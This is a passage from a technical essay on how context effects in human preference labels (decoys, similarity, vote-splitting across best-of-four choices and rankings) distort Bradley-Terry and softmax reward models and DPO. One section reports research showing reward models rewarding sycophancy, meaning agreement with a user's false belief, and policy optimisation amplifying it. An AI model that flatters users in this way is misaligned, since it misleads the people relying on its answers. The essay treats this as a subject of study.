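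Roe and colleagues reproduce this pattern with cars A and B, which score (1, 3) and (3, 1) on economy and quality. The standard R, at (0.5, 3.1), resembles A but has half the economy. The standard T, at (2.5, 1.1), is close to B. The last column of the table gives Roe and colleagues' predictions, and the other figures follow from their parameters.

| Comparison | Average lead gained per step | Standard deviation per step | Share choosing the first car |
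|---|---|---|---|
| A against R | 0.34 | 0.7 | 99% |
| B against R | 0.26 | 4.3 | 63% |
| B against T | 0.34 | 0.7 | 99% |
| A against T | 0.42 | 3.2 | 77% |
| A against B | 0.08 | 3.8 | 55% |

A's average lead over B is 0.08 whether they are compared directly, against R (0.34 − 0.26) or against T (0.42 − 0.34). A also has a larger average lead over T than B has, but it beats T much less often.

The difference comes from how much the lead fluctuates. A and R have almost the same quality, so A's lead over R grows by 1 point when the buyer thinks about economy and shrinks by only 0.2 when the buyer thinks about quality. B's lead over R grows by 5 points on economy and shrinks by 4.2 on quality, so the winner depends heavily on which attribute the buyer considered last. This lead fluctuates about six times as much per step as the lead between A and R. The factor of 1.3 from inhibition is minor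 by comparison, and Roe and colleagues get the same result whether they set the inhibition between similar cars at .025 or at zero.

Mellers and Biagini proposed instead that people give less weight to an attribute when the options are similar on it. The weights that determine the average leads would then vary from pair to pair, whereas MDFT keeps the same attention probabilities for every pair. The two accounts differ on majority cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. A buyer who follows MDFT and starts each choice from neutral cannot produce such a cycle, because A's average lead over C equals A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. In their survey of preference-learning methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) attribute cycles in human preferences to different attributes dominating different comparisons, which fits shifting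 weights better than MDFT. But when labels are pooled, disagreement between raters can also produce a cycle.

### What a Bradley-Terry fit does with these pairs

Take the predicted choices as labels. From the two comparisons with R, the Bradley-Terry formula gives

r(A) − r(R) = ln(99/1) = 4.60 and r(B) − r(R) = ln(63/37) = 0.53

so A's score is 4.06 above B's, and the fitted model expects A to beat B 98% of the time. The theory that generated the labels puts the figure at 55%. The two comparisons with T give B a score 3.39 above A's, or a win rate of 97% for B. The same nearly indifferent buyer appears to have an overwhelming preference, and its direction depends on which standard the developers happened to use.

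Adding the direct comparison between A and B to the training data may not fix this. With equal numbers of labels for A against B, A against T and B against T, the best-fitting scores still rank B first and give it a 55% chance of beating A, even though 55% of the labels for that pair choose A. The majority choice is right for all three pairs, but the near-unanimous preference for B over T raises B's score too much.

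A more balanced dataset produces a better ranking. If all four comparisons with R and T are equally common, the errors largely offset each other, and the fitted model predicts that A beats B 63% of the time. Its predictions still differ from each of the four observed shares by 14 percentage points, and more labels of the same kind would not reduce this error.

The distortion should therefore be worst when some answers are compared mostly with similar answers and others mostly with very different ones. Suppose a developer corrects one mistake in an answer and 95% of raters prefer the corrected copy, while the original ties with a very different answer from another model. Bradley-Terry then implies that 95% of raters would also prefer the corrected copy to the different answer. MDFT suggests a much smaller majority, because raters would still have to weigh all the other differences between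 the two.

Direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, has the same problem. Raheja and Pochhi explain that it still uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn each pair into individual scores, which discards information about how the two responses relate.

### The pattern in human choices

He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study a family of models that separates quality from comparability:

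P(i chosen over j) = F([u(i) − u(j)] / distance(i, j))

Here u is the value of an option and F is an increasing function. For a given gap in value, a greater distance brings the choice closer to 50-50. MDFT with no inhibition and a fixed deadline belongs to this family, and its distance is the standard deviation of the lead. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every pair is equally far apart.

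He and Natenzon prove that these models have exactly one testable implication, which they call moderate transitivity. Suppose people choose i over j 60% of the time and j over k 80% of the time. Moderate transitivity requires them to choose i over k more than 60% of the time. Strong transitivity, which Bradley-Terry implies, requires more than 80%, and weak transitivity requires only at least 50%.

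An example attributed to the statistician L. J. Savage shows why strong transitivity is too strict. A child cannot decide between a pony and a bicycle, and is then offered a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell. The child would instantly pick it over the plain bicycle but still hesitates between it and the pony. Under strong transitivity, the child would have to pick the bicycle with the bell over the pony just as reliably as over the plain bicycle.

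Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo found the same thing in 1969 when they asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those two figures imply that the differently shaped rectangle would beat the similar one 74% of the time, but the inmates split evenly between them.

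An experiment with lotteries comes even closer to the example with R and T. Alireza Soltani, Benedetto De Martino and Colin Camerer (2012) adjusted a safe lottery and a risky one until each of 21 students found the two about equally attractive. The students then chose between each of these and other lotteries. They chose a lottery slightly better than the safe one 95% of the time over the safe lottery and 78% of the time over the risky one. Under Bradley-Terry, these rates imply that the risky lottery beats the safe one 84% of the time. A lottery slightly worse than the safe one lost to the safe lottery 96% of the time and to the risky one 67% of the time, which implies that the safe lottery beats the risky one 92% of the time. The students' actual choices therefore lead to opposite conclusions about two lotteries they valued about equally.

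The same should hold for written answers if raters find nearly identical ones easier to compare, but the experiments do not show how large the effect would be in text.

### Responses from earlier screens

So far every choice has started from neutral, but in MDFT earlier choices can leave a preference in the starting state, P(0). In a pair, a starting lead of d(0) adds k^t × d(0) to the lead after t steps, so its effect fades at the same rate as that of any other consideration.

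Suppose a buyer starts choosing between A and B with B already 10 points ahead, a little less than the lead's long-run standard deviation of 11. After 10 steps, the buyer picks A 30% of the time, compared with 53% if neither option starts ahead. After 50 steps, the buyer picks A 53% of the time, compared with 55%. Earlier screens would therefore affect a hurried rater's choice much more than a patient rater's.

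Inhibition also prolongs the bias. Half of a starting lead disappears in about 11 steps when inhibition is .001 and in about 19 when it is .025. In this example, B stays ahead for an average of 35 steps with the weaker inhibition and 47 with the stronger. Inhibition can therefore determine whether the bias towards B lasts until deliberation ends, although it does not create that bias.

The best-known experiments on earlier options show contrast rather than persistence, so they do not fit this account well. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Simonson and Tversky had people choose among computers that differed in memory and price. Everyone finished with the same two pairs, in which each extra kilobyte of memory cost $2. In those final pairs, people chose the computer with more memory 52% of the time if three earlier pairs had priced each extra kilobyte at $4, but only 18% of the time if the earlier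 pairs had priced it at 50 cents.

That could be sensible behaviour, since earlier prices tell a shopper what counts as a good deal. Simonson and Tversky therefore repeated the experiment with gifts that combined cash and coupons for books or discs, and promised one participant their chosen gift. In the later pairs, the gift with more cash offered an extra $10 for each coupon given up. Participants chose that gift 73% of the time after seeing pairs with a rate of $5 per coupon, but 47% of the time after pairs with a rate of $15. This result is harder to justify, because the rate in an earlier pair gives no information about how much a person would enjoy a book.

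A single earlier pair was enough to change people's choices. One group first chose between two computers where extra memory was very expensive, and 91% took the one with less memory. In the second pair, 62% chose the computer with more memory. Another group first saw a pair where extra memory was very cheap, and 94% took the one with more. In the same second pair, only 32% chose more memory. If P(0) carried over a liking for the kind of computer a person had just picked, the two groups should have differed in the opposite direction. MDFT could describe the result by letting earlier pairs change the values in the matrix M, so that $200 seems like less money after a bad deal, but it has no rule for when or how much those values change.

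Raters might show the same contrast with length and thoroughness. After seeing several pairs in which a slightly more thorough answer was far longer, they could find a moderately longer answer worth the extra length. No experiment described here tests this with written responses.

Having seen an option earlier also differs from having it in the current choice set. In another of Simonson and Tversky's experiments, all 120 participants first studied five microwave ovens. Half then chose between an Emerson and a Panasonic, and 43% of them chose the Panasonic. The other half could also choose a second Panasonic, a larger model with a much smaller discount, and 60% of them chose the first Panasonic. Both groups had studied the second Panasonic, but it apparently helped the first one much more when it was available to choose.

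A decoy seen earlier may still affect later choices. Shen and Liu (2016), in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, studied people who had chosen a target from a set with a decoy. When these people later faced a set designed to produce a compromise effect, they were less likely to favour the compromise than people who had chosen the equivalent option from a pair. However, a decoy also changes who picks the target, so the two groups may have had different tastes from the start.

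Developers can reduce such effects by showing unrelated pairs in a different random order to each rater. They cannot reorder the turns of a conversation, so everyone who labels the fifth reply has already read the same four replies, and any resulting bias will be in the same direction in every label.

### Close pairs and hidden differences

A split near 50-50 can mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one is much better but raters cannot easily tell. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, builds a model of labelling around this distinction. The log odds of choosing one response over the other are

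η + β × Δ

where Δ is the difference in value that the rater would find after full deliberation, β is the amount of attention that the difference receives, and η is a default tendency that has nothing to do with value, such as a preference for a familiar format. A fluent answer with a subtle error might differ greatly from a correct one, but if raters miss the error, β is close to zero and the labels look like a tie.

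Bradley-Terry treats β as equal for all pairs. Xing shows that uneven attention can reverse a ranking, as uneven similarity did with car T. In one example, A is better than B and B is better than C. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. All three majorities are correct, but the fitted scores put B above A. No other method of analysis can be sure of recovering the truth from the labels alone, because many combinations of value, attention and default predict exactly the same choices.

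Weak signals also take more labels to detect. By Xing's formula, finding the better of two responses with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 81 independent labels if raters split 55 to 45, compared with at least 3 if they split 77 to 23. The minimum is the same whether a 55-45 split comes from a small difference between the responses or from a large one that raters mostly overlook.

Xing looked for signs of this in real votes from Chatbot Arena. If each model had a single score, the log odds would sum to zero around any loop of pairs, which is the product rule in another form. For the cars, the log odds around the loop from A to B to T and back to A sum to 0.20 + 4.60 − 1.21, or about 3.6, so no set of scores can reproduce all three shares.

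After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Giving each model a single score could not account for 4.2% of the sum of squares of the log odds. Chance alone would produce about 2.5%, and it produced 4.2% or more in fewer than one in a hundred simulations (p = .008). The votes therefore don't fit a single score per model, but the misfit is small. The best set of scores loses about 0.003 bits of information per vote, and more than half of that is probably noise. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the result weakened to p = .06.

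The cause of the misfit is uncertain. Xing points out that the votes combine many prompts and many people, and this alone could produce it. For example, one model may do well against a second on coding questions and badly against a third on poetry. The analysis also compares whole models, while similarity and attention vary from one pair of answers to the next. The result is equally consistent with uneven attention and with the similarity effect in MDFT.

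The test would also miss some biases. If earlier screens make raters favour every concise answer by the same amount, the log odds still sum to zero around each loop. Xing notes that Bradley-Terry can represent a default of this kind, and that the fitted reward then includes it as though it were part of the answer's value.

Response times could supply some of the missing information. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The task had a correct answer and involved only one attribute, so it was much simpler than comparing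 two essays.

Under MDFT, response times would be harder to interpret for written answers. A rater's preference swings widely between two dissimilar answers, so it can reach the decision threshold quickly even when neither answer is better. Preference changes little when the answers are near-copies, and the rater could take a long time to choose. A slow choice might therefore indicate a small difference in quality or just a close resemblance, and distinguishing the two would require measuring similarity as well as response time.

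## Labels collected from three or more responses at once

Many preference datasets present their labels as pairs even though raters saw three or more responses on one screen. A rater who picks the best of four answers, or ranks all four, sees enough options for every context effect in MDFT to occur. The pairs used to train the reward model usually don't record the other answers the rater saw.

### Best-of-four choices and split rankings

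The practice dates from the first work on RLHF for language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had raters read a passage and pick the best of four continuations or summaries. Reading the passage takes time, and offering four options instead of two yields more information about preferences from each reading. They trained their reward model on about 5,000 such choices for each style of continuation and up to 60,000 for summaries, using the softmax choice loss with all four responses in the denominator.

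The four responses often came from the same language model, so many of them were alike. Ziegler and colleagues note that similar outputs played a large role in training and that choosing between them often had no clear right answer. When the researchers labelled the same sets of four, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired raters 38% of the time on which continuation was most positive and 46% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts. Such low agreement suggests that many choices were close, and a decoy would have the most influence on close choices. But people may also have disagreed because they applied different standards.

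In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. The researchers then split each ranking into every pair it implied. A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36.

Pairs from the same ranking often share a response. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each of the K responses in a ranking could appear in K − 1 separate updates. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses. As Lambert explains, the averaging also keeps prompts with more responses from having more weight. But it does not address context effects, because the loss for each pair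 still contains only two scores.

Later descriptions of the InstructGPT data often leave out that raters ranked up to nine responses at a time. For example, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, lists the data among datasets that give each prompt one preferred and one non-preferred response. This is accurate for the training format but omits how the rankings were collected.

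### How recent datasets collect labels

Researchers still use larger choice sets. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta with 233,319 "comparisons". In each, a person chose a preferred response from four, the number the researchers describe as the usual maximum.

*IndoPref* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) derives its 4,099 Indonesian preference pairs from annotations of five responses to each of 522 prompts, although it describes the pairs as explicit pairwise judgements. Annotators saw all five responses, rated each from 1 to 5 for relevance and for fluency, and then picked the one they liked best overall. The researchers converted these annotations into pairs afterwards. Two features of this format could encourage a decoy effect. The ratings give each response a pair of numbers, much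 like the price and quality figures in the 1982 experiments. Two of the five responses also came from GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, so one may sometimes have read like a weaker version of the other. The study was not designed to test for such an effect.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which about 1,000 people ranked four responses to each prompt. Three responses reflected different opinions on how best to answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had 982 people rank the favourite answer from the earlier survey and two rewrites of it. The researchers then split each ranking into pairs to check whether a set of written criteria could predict people's preferences. All three versions were closely related, so a decoy effect on a dissimilar competitor could not arise. OpenAI used the survey to revise its guidelines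 for model behaviour, but neither study shows how the company collects labels for its reward models.

Other datasets do consist of pairs. *mR3* (2025), which trains reward models in many languages, uses Chatbot Arena votes between two chatbots and about 40,000 pairwise samples from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). Three to five annotators judge each *HelpSteer3-Preference* sample, but they all compare the same two responses.

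The similarity of the responses on a screen also varies. Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four ordinary responses to everyday prompts from each of 21 language models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a response that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained one that put economic and physical security first. When they instead asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes a similar one less likely.

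The method was designed for learning from people with different values, but it should also show raters fewer near-copies. In Community Alignment, it produced three of the four opening responses. The fourth was an ordinary response from Meta's Llama model and could still resemble one of the others.

*Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers a model trained on images and text, describes another way to reduce near-copies. The developers filter candidate responses by wording, meaning and length before annotators compare several of them on a five-point scale. They are also wary of training pairs that match a good answer with a copy containing deliberate errors, because reward models tend to learn the traces of the editing. Such a copy would be an ideal decoy if raters saw it next to the original and a different answer.

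### A decoy among three answers

Suppose a user asks how to remove limescale from a kettle. Answer A is long and gives two methods, exact amounts and a warning to rinse the kettle afterwards. Answer B describes one method in three sentences. Answer D is a copy of A that repeats a paragraph and omits the warning, so it is longer and less complete than A. D is still more complete than B, but much longer.

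Let raters choose as MDFT predicts in one of Roe and colleagues' car simulations, where a decoy raises A's share from 45% to 65%, and assume that almost nobody picks D. When raters see only A and B, the best-fitting scores satisfy

r(A) − r(B) = ln(.45/.55) ≈ −0.20

When they also see D, the softmax choice loss gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(.65/.35) ≈ +0.62

The first reward model ranks B above A and the second ranks A above B, although neither answer has changed. D's score doesn't affect the softmax ratio of A to B, so the model can match the new shares only by changing the scores of A and B.

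Assuming that nobody picks D gives a cautious estimate of A's lead over B. If A's share is 65%, any choices of D come out of the remaining 35%, which increases the lead. With 1% for D, the lead is ln(.65/.34), or about 0.65. D's score would then be about 4.2 below A's, a huge gap for a repeated paragraph and a missing warning.

Policy training magnifies the change. Under the usual objective with its KL penalty β, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of producing A instead of B by exp([r(A) − r(B)]/β). If the starting model produces the two equally often and β is 0.1, then when the trained policy gives one of these two answers, it gives A 12% of the time with the first set of scores and 99.8% with the second. Ziegler and colleagues used this value of β for news summaries, though they also rescaled their rewards.

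Roe and colleagues predicted the shift of 20 percentage points for cars, using parameters they set by hand. Huber and colleagues measured an average shift of 9 points with numerical options, which would take A from 45% to 54% and the fitted gap from −0.20 to +0.16. This would still reverse the order, because any shift of more than 5 points takes A above 50%. The experiments on words and pictures suggest a smaller effect or none for ordinary written answers, in which case the reward model would keep B ahead.

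### Copies that split the vote

A copy as good as the original causes the opposite error, and can do so without changing anyone's judgement. In the pet example from Xu and colleagues, people choose among "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half prefer dogs, and the half who prefer cats split evenly between "cat" and "feline". Softmax scores fitted to these choices put "dog" above "cat" by ln(.50/.25), or about 0.69, even though equal numbers of people prefer each animal.

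The less popular option can even rank higher, as car B did when A′ joined the set. In another of their examples, 60% of people like messages y₁ and y₂ equally, and the other 40% like y₃. When all three are on offer, the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%, so y₃'s fitted score is higher than y₁'s or y₂'s by ln(.4/.3), about 0.29. If people saw only y₂ and y₃, y₂'s fitted score would be higher by ln(.6/.4), about 0.41.

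Xu and colleagues prove when this reversal happens in a large dataset. In their population of two types, each person is indifferent among messages of the kind they like, and the reward model gives a single score to each kind. Let p be the share of people who like the first kind, ζ the share of the starting model's messages that belong to it, and n the number of messages in each choice set, generated independently. If n is at least 3 and

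p < (ζ − ζⁿ) / [1 − ζⁿ − (1 − ζ)ⁿ]

then the trained policy almost never produces the first kind once there are enough labels. The right-hand side is the average share of the first kind among the messages in sets that contain both kinds. The reversal therefore occurs when people choose that kind less often than its share of the options would suggest.

With two messages per set, the share of people who must like a kind of message for it to win is always one half, so a kind that most people like wins. With three, this threshold is (1 + ζ)/3, where ζ is the starting model's probability of producing that kind, and it approaches ζ as the sets grow. In the researchers' simulations, 60% of people liked the first kind and the starting model produced it 80% of the time. The threshold is exactly 60% for sets of three, so the two kinds would tie, and about 66% for sets of four. Policies trained on pairs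 consistently produced the majority's favourite, while those trained on larger sets consistently produced the other kind. Direct preference optimization fails under the same condition. A starting model that already favours what most people like makes the problem worse, because more of the messages in each set are ones the majority likes, and they split its vote.

The near-total disappearance of the popular kind depends on the strength of the KL penalty. The objective multiplies the reward by the number of labels but keeps the penalty's coefficient, β, fixed, so the penalty matters less as the dataset grows. If the penalty grew with the reward, the policy would favor the less popular kind without abandoning the popular one.

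They also tested the idea with real language models, using a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 usually gave a concise answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. One training set had 800 pairs with an answer from each model, and the other had 800 sets of four with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. GPT-4 simulated the human raters. They told it to choose the best concise answer 30% of the time, and the best answer for someone trying to learn more the other 70%. It picked an answer from GPT-4 about 70% of the time in both the pairs and the sets of four.

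The researchers then tested reward models, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, on 1,000 new pairs. The model trained on pairs identified the preferred answer about 70% of the time. The model trained on sets of four did so less than 50% of the time, worse than guessing, because it tended to give GPT-3.5's answers higher scores. The softmax implies this result, since three GPT-4 answers sharing 70% of the choices get about 23% each, compared with 30% for the lone GPT-3.5 answer, which puts GPT-3.5's score ahead by about 0.25.

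Because the choices were simulated, the experiment provides little evidence about how people judge answers. It is also not evidence of attraction or lateral inhibition, because the combined share of GPT-4's answers stayed near 70% and the simulated raters split that share among nearly equivalent answers. The reward model went wrong because its loss assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives.

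### Good copies, bad copies and the form of the label

The direction of the error therefore depends on the copy's quality. The table below adds a copy of the long answer about the kettle as a third option alongside A and B. The second row assumes fixed tastes, so A and an equally good copy share A's 45%. The third row uses MDFT's prediction for a decoy.

| Shown with A and B | A | B | Copy | Fitted lead of A over B |
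|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 55% | | −0.20 |
| An equally good copy of A | 22.5% | 55% | 22.5% | −0.89 |
| A slightly worse copy of A | 65% | 35% | about 0% | +0.62 |

A near-equal copy of A lowers A's learned reward, and an inferior copy raises it. The first error is more likely with written answers, because it only requires that raters have trouble choosing between two good versions of the same answer. The second requires the copy to change how raters compare A with B, and the evidence that this happens with text is weak.

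Asking raters for a full ranking fixes the first error but not the second. The next table compares label formats using the message example, with shares of 30%, 30% and 40%, and the decoy example from the table above. It assumes that people rank equally good messages in random order, that everyone ranks D last, and that 65% rank A above B when D is present.

| Label and loss | Lead of y₁ over y₃, with the equal copy y₂ | Lead of A over B, with the decoy D |
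|---|---|---|
| Pair shown alone | +0.41 | −0.20 |
| One choice, softmax | −0.29 | +0.62 |
| One choice, split into pairs of chosen and rejected | −0.29 | +0.62 |
| Full ranking, Plackett-Luce | +0.69 | +0.62 |
| Full ranking, split into all pairs | +0.41 | +0.62 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that converting choices from larger sets into pairs could give more robust results. The table shows that this works for rankings but not for single choices. Someone who picks y₂ also prefers y₁ to y₃, but only a ranking records that preference, and splitting a single choice into pairs cannot recover it. Community Alignment contains single choices from four responses, so splitting them would leave this error in place.

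The Plackett-Luce loss gets the order right but overstates the gap between y₁ and y₃, since +0.69 implies that 67% of people prefer y₁ when only 60% do. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* compares this loss with training on split pairs, using the same rankings of three to five images. A vision-language model produced those rankings, so the comparison cannot show how either loss handles context effects in human judgement.

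Splitting rankings can also create an error that resembles a decoy effect, even when raters show no such effect. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Three of the five prefer blue to red, so a reward model trained only on that comparison would put blue ahead.

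Training on all the pairs puts red ahead instead. Bradley-Terry training orders the colours by their Borda counts, where a colour gets one point each time someone ranks it above another. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. The fitted scores give red a 58% chance of beating blue, but it wins only 40% of the time. Green is in the position of a decoy because all five people rank red above it but only three rank blue above it. An inferior response can therefore raise another response's learned reward even if seeing it changes nobody's opinion of the two better ones.

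## Whether a reward model learns context effects as preferences

A standard reward model scores each response on its own. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), a comparison of AI judges, points out that five of its nine bias tests don't apply to such a model, because those tests reorder the responses or refer to them by label.

A decoy can therefore affect the scores only through the training labels. Its influence may average out, add noise, or raise the score of whatever features the favoured responses share, depending on how decoys are spread across the data.

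### When the influence averages out

Suppose A and B are equally good, and raters choose A over B with probability .69 when the decoy is near A and .31 when it is near B. These are Roe and colleagues' predictions for a buyer who attends equally to both attributes. If a share q of the sets has the decoy near A and the rest have it near B, then

P(A over B) = .69q + .31(1 − q) = .31 + .38q

and the Bradley-Terry fit sets r(A) − r(B) to the log odds of that figure. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a shift of 9 points, the average that Huber and colleagues measured.

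| Share of decoys near A (q) | A's share | Learned gap | Learned gap with a 9-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| .5 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| .6 | 54% | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| .8 | 61% | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.80 | 0.36 |

Most real sets probably contain no decoy, which makes the gap smaller. If 10% of sets have a decoy near A, 2% have one near B and the rest have none, A's share is 51.5% and the gap is 0.06.

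Balanced decoys still shrink the learned reward gap when one response is better. Suppose raters who see only the pair choose A 70% of the time, which gives a gap of 0.85. If decoys add 0.80 to the log odds in half of the sets and subtract 0.80 in the other half, A wins 84% of the time in one half and 51% in the other. The average is 67.5%, which gives a learned gap of 0.73. The reward model still ranks A and B correctly, but the decoys' influence acts as extra noise and makes its predictions less confident.

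Raters rarely judge the same pair often enough for the effects of decoys to average out within that pair. The effects average out across prompts instead, because a reward model gives similar scores to responses with similar features. So A and B are better understood as two styles, such as long and short answers, and q as a property of the whole dataset.

Even a consistent bias between styles can disappear from the scores. Xing shows that a Bradley-Terry fit discards any part of the log odds that runs in a cycle. If three styles are equally good, but decoys add 0.80 to the log odds of choosing long answers over short ones, short over bulleted, and bulleted over long, every comparison is biased but the best-fitting scores are equal. If decoys instead add 0.40 for long over short, 0.40 for short over bulleted and 0.80 for long over bulleted, the scores can match all three biases exactly, and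 the reward model learns the whole bias as a preference for long answers.

### When decoys go with a style

A lasting bias therefore requires decoys to appear more often beside one kind of response. The model that writes the responses could cause this. Suppose it generates each response independently and writes long answers 80% of the time. In sets of three that include a long answer A and a short answer B, the third answer is then long 80% of the time. If the third is a slightly worse version of whichever answer it resembles, q is .8 and the learned gap favours long answers by 0.46.

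An attraction effect would thus reinforce the starting model's habits, whereas the vote-splitting that Xu and colleagues found works against them. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is stronger in preference data.

The decoys complicate the calculation because they are also long answers and usually lose. If a reward model can detect their flaws, such as repetition or a missing step, it can give them low scores without penalising length. Otherwise, it would lower its scores for long answers in general, which would offset some of the bias.

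In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's false belief, as a bias that enters the reward in the same way. They show that a reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses can come only from pairs that contain one of each. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the labels, the average reward gap has the same sign as the average log odds that the agreeing response wins.

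The same test works for long and short answers, though a simple count of wins can mislead. If long answers win 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs and 1% of the time in the tenth, they win 54% overall. But their average log odds are about −0.09, because the heavy losses outweigh the narrow wins. A decoy bias that gives long answers a small advantage in many close pairs could therefore fail to raise their average reward if a few long answers are very bad.

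### Why test accuracy can miss the bias

Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it picks the response that raters chose in labels kept out of training. If those labels come from the same kind of screen as the training labels, they contain the same bias. In the example with q at .8, a reward model that prefers A agrees with 61% of the test labels. One that correctly scores A and B as equal picks between them at random, so it agrees with only 50%. The biased model scores higher on this test, even though raters who saw A and B alone would split evenly.

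Lambert calls reward-model accuracy a "proxy for a proxy", because predicting labels already stands in for improving the language model that developers will train. *Aligning to Illusions* shows how weakly accuracy can be connected to that improvement. Wenbin Wu trained reward models on labels after swapping some of the chosen and rejected responses. Swapping 10% at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. When Wu swapped 30%, the smaller of two reward models reversed 40% of its preferences if the swaps affected the closest pairs, compared with 23% if they affected the clearest ones. Decoys should also mostly affect close pairs.

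Wu's results also suggest that noise in the labels can bias a reward model. The correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were swapped, so the model relied more on length when it had little else to learn from. However, random swaps disturb the labels more crudely than decoys do, and Wu did not test whether context effects have the same result.

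### What policy training does with the gap

Once the gap is in the reward, policy training treats it like any other difference in quality. Shapira and colleagues derive an exact formula for how much the best policy changes the share of responses with some feature. With β as the KL penalty, it is

change in share = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β)

where g is 1 for responses with the feature and 0 for the others, and both the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's responses. The feature becomes more common if responses that have it tend to carry larger weights, exp(r/β).

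Suppose the starting model writes long and short answers equally often, and the reward for long answers is 0.46 higher, entirely because of decoys. With β at 1, the share of long answers rises from 50% to 61%. With β at 0.1, it rises to 99%. Even a 9-point decoy effect, which creates a reward gap of 0.22, raises the share to 90% when β is 0.1.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several samples has a similar effect without further training. If half of the samples are long and only style affects the score, the best of four is long 94% of the time. Real responses also differ in quality, which would weaken this tendency.

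Shapira and colleagues tested whether optimisation amplifies a bias already in the reward, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement earned a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger sample made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. This supports the claim about amplification, although the bias they tested does not involve decoys. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same reasoning to changes in the rater's state.

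Direct preference optimization inherits the bias because it fits the same labels with the same formula. It replaces r(A) − r(B) in the Bradley-Terry loss with

β × [ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B))]

where π is the new policy and π₀ the starting one. If 61% of the labels favour A, the loss is smallest when this expression equals 0.46. The policy's odds of writing A instead of B then rise by a factor of exp(0.46/β), exactly as they do with a separate reward model. The decoy appears in neither loss.

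### Models that read the responses together

A reward model that reads the whole set of responses could learn that A beats B by 0.80 beside one decoy and loses to B by 0.80 beside another. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built such a model for questions about images and videos. It reads all the responses as one sequence and gives each a score. They train it with the softmax choice loss. The softmax formula implies strict independence when each response's score is fixed, but in this model a score can change with the other responses in the set.

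The design used by Yang and colleagues limits which context effects the model can represent. A response's score can depend on the responses before it in the sequence but not on those after it. A decoy can therefore change the scores of both A and B if it is listed first, but neither score if it is listed last. Yang and colleagues shuffle the responses during training to prevent a bias towards any position. With three responses, this would put the decoy last in a third of the possible orderings.

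Scoring the responses together improved accuracy on average, but not on every benchmark. With one base model, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 64.8% with joint scoring and 54.0% when responses were scored singly. With another, the averages were 65.1% and 63.0%, and single scoring was more accurate on three of the six. Joint scoring was more accurate on both benchmarks that required choosing the best of four responses.

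That advantage could come from better judgement, from predicting the raters' context effects, or from both, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. A joint model also may not see every response the raters saw. For one of the benchmarks, people ranked eight responses to each question, and Yang and colleagues then kept a random four.

A joint model's output can depend on which options are in the set. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) shows this for a commercial model called Jev, which takes a text and a list of labels, such as the possible purposes of a bank customer's message, and returns a probability for each label. Adding one label typically shifted the log odds between the correct label and its strongest rival by 0.20 to 0.52, after allowing for random variation between runs. The shift was only 0.01 to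 0.03 for a model that scored each label separately.

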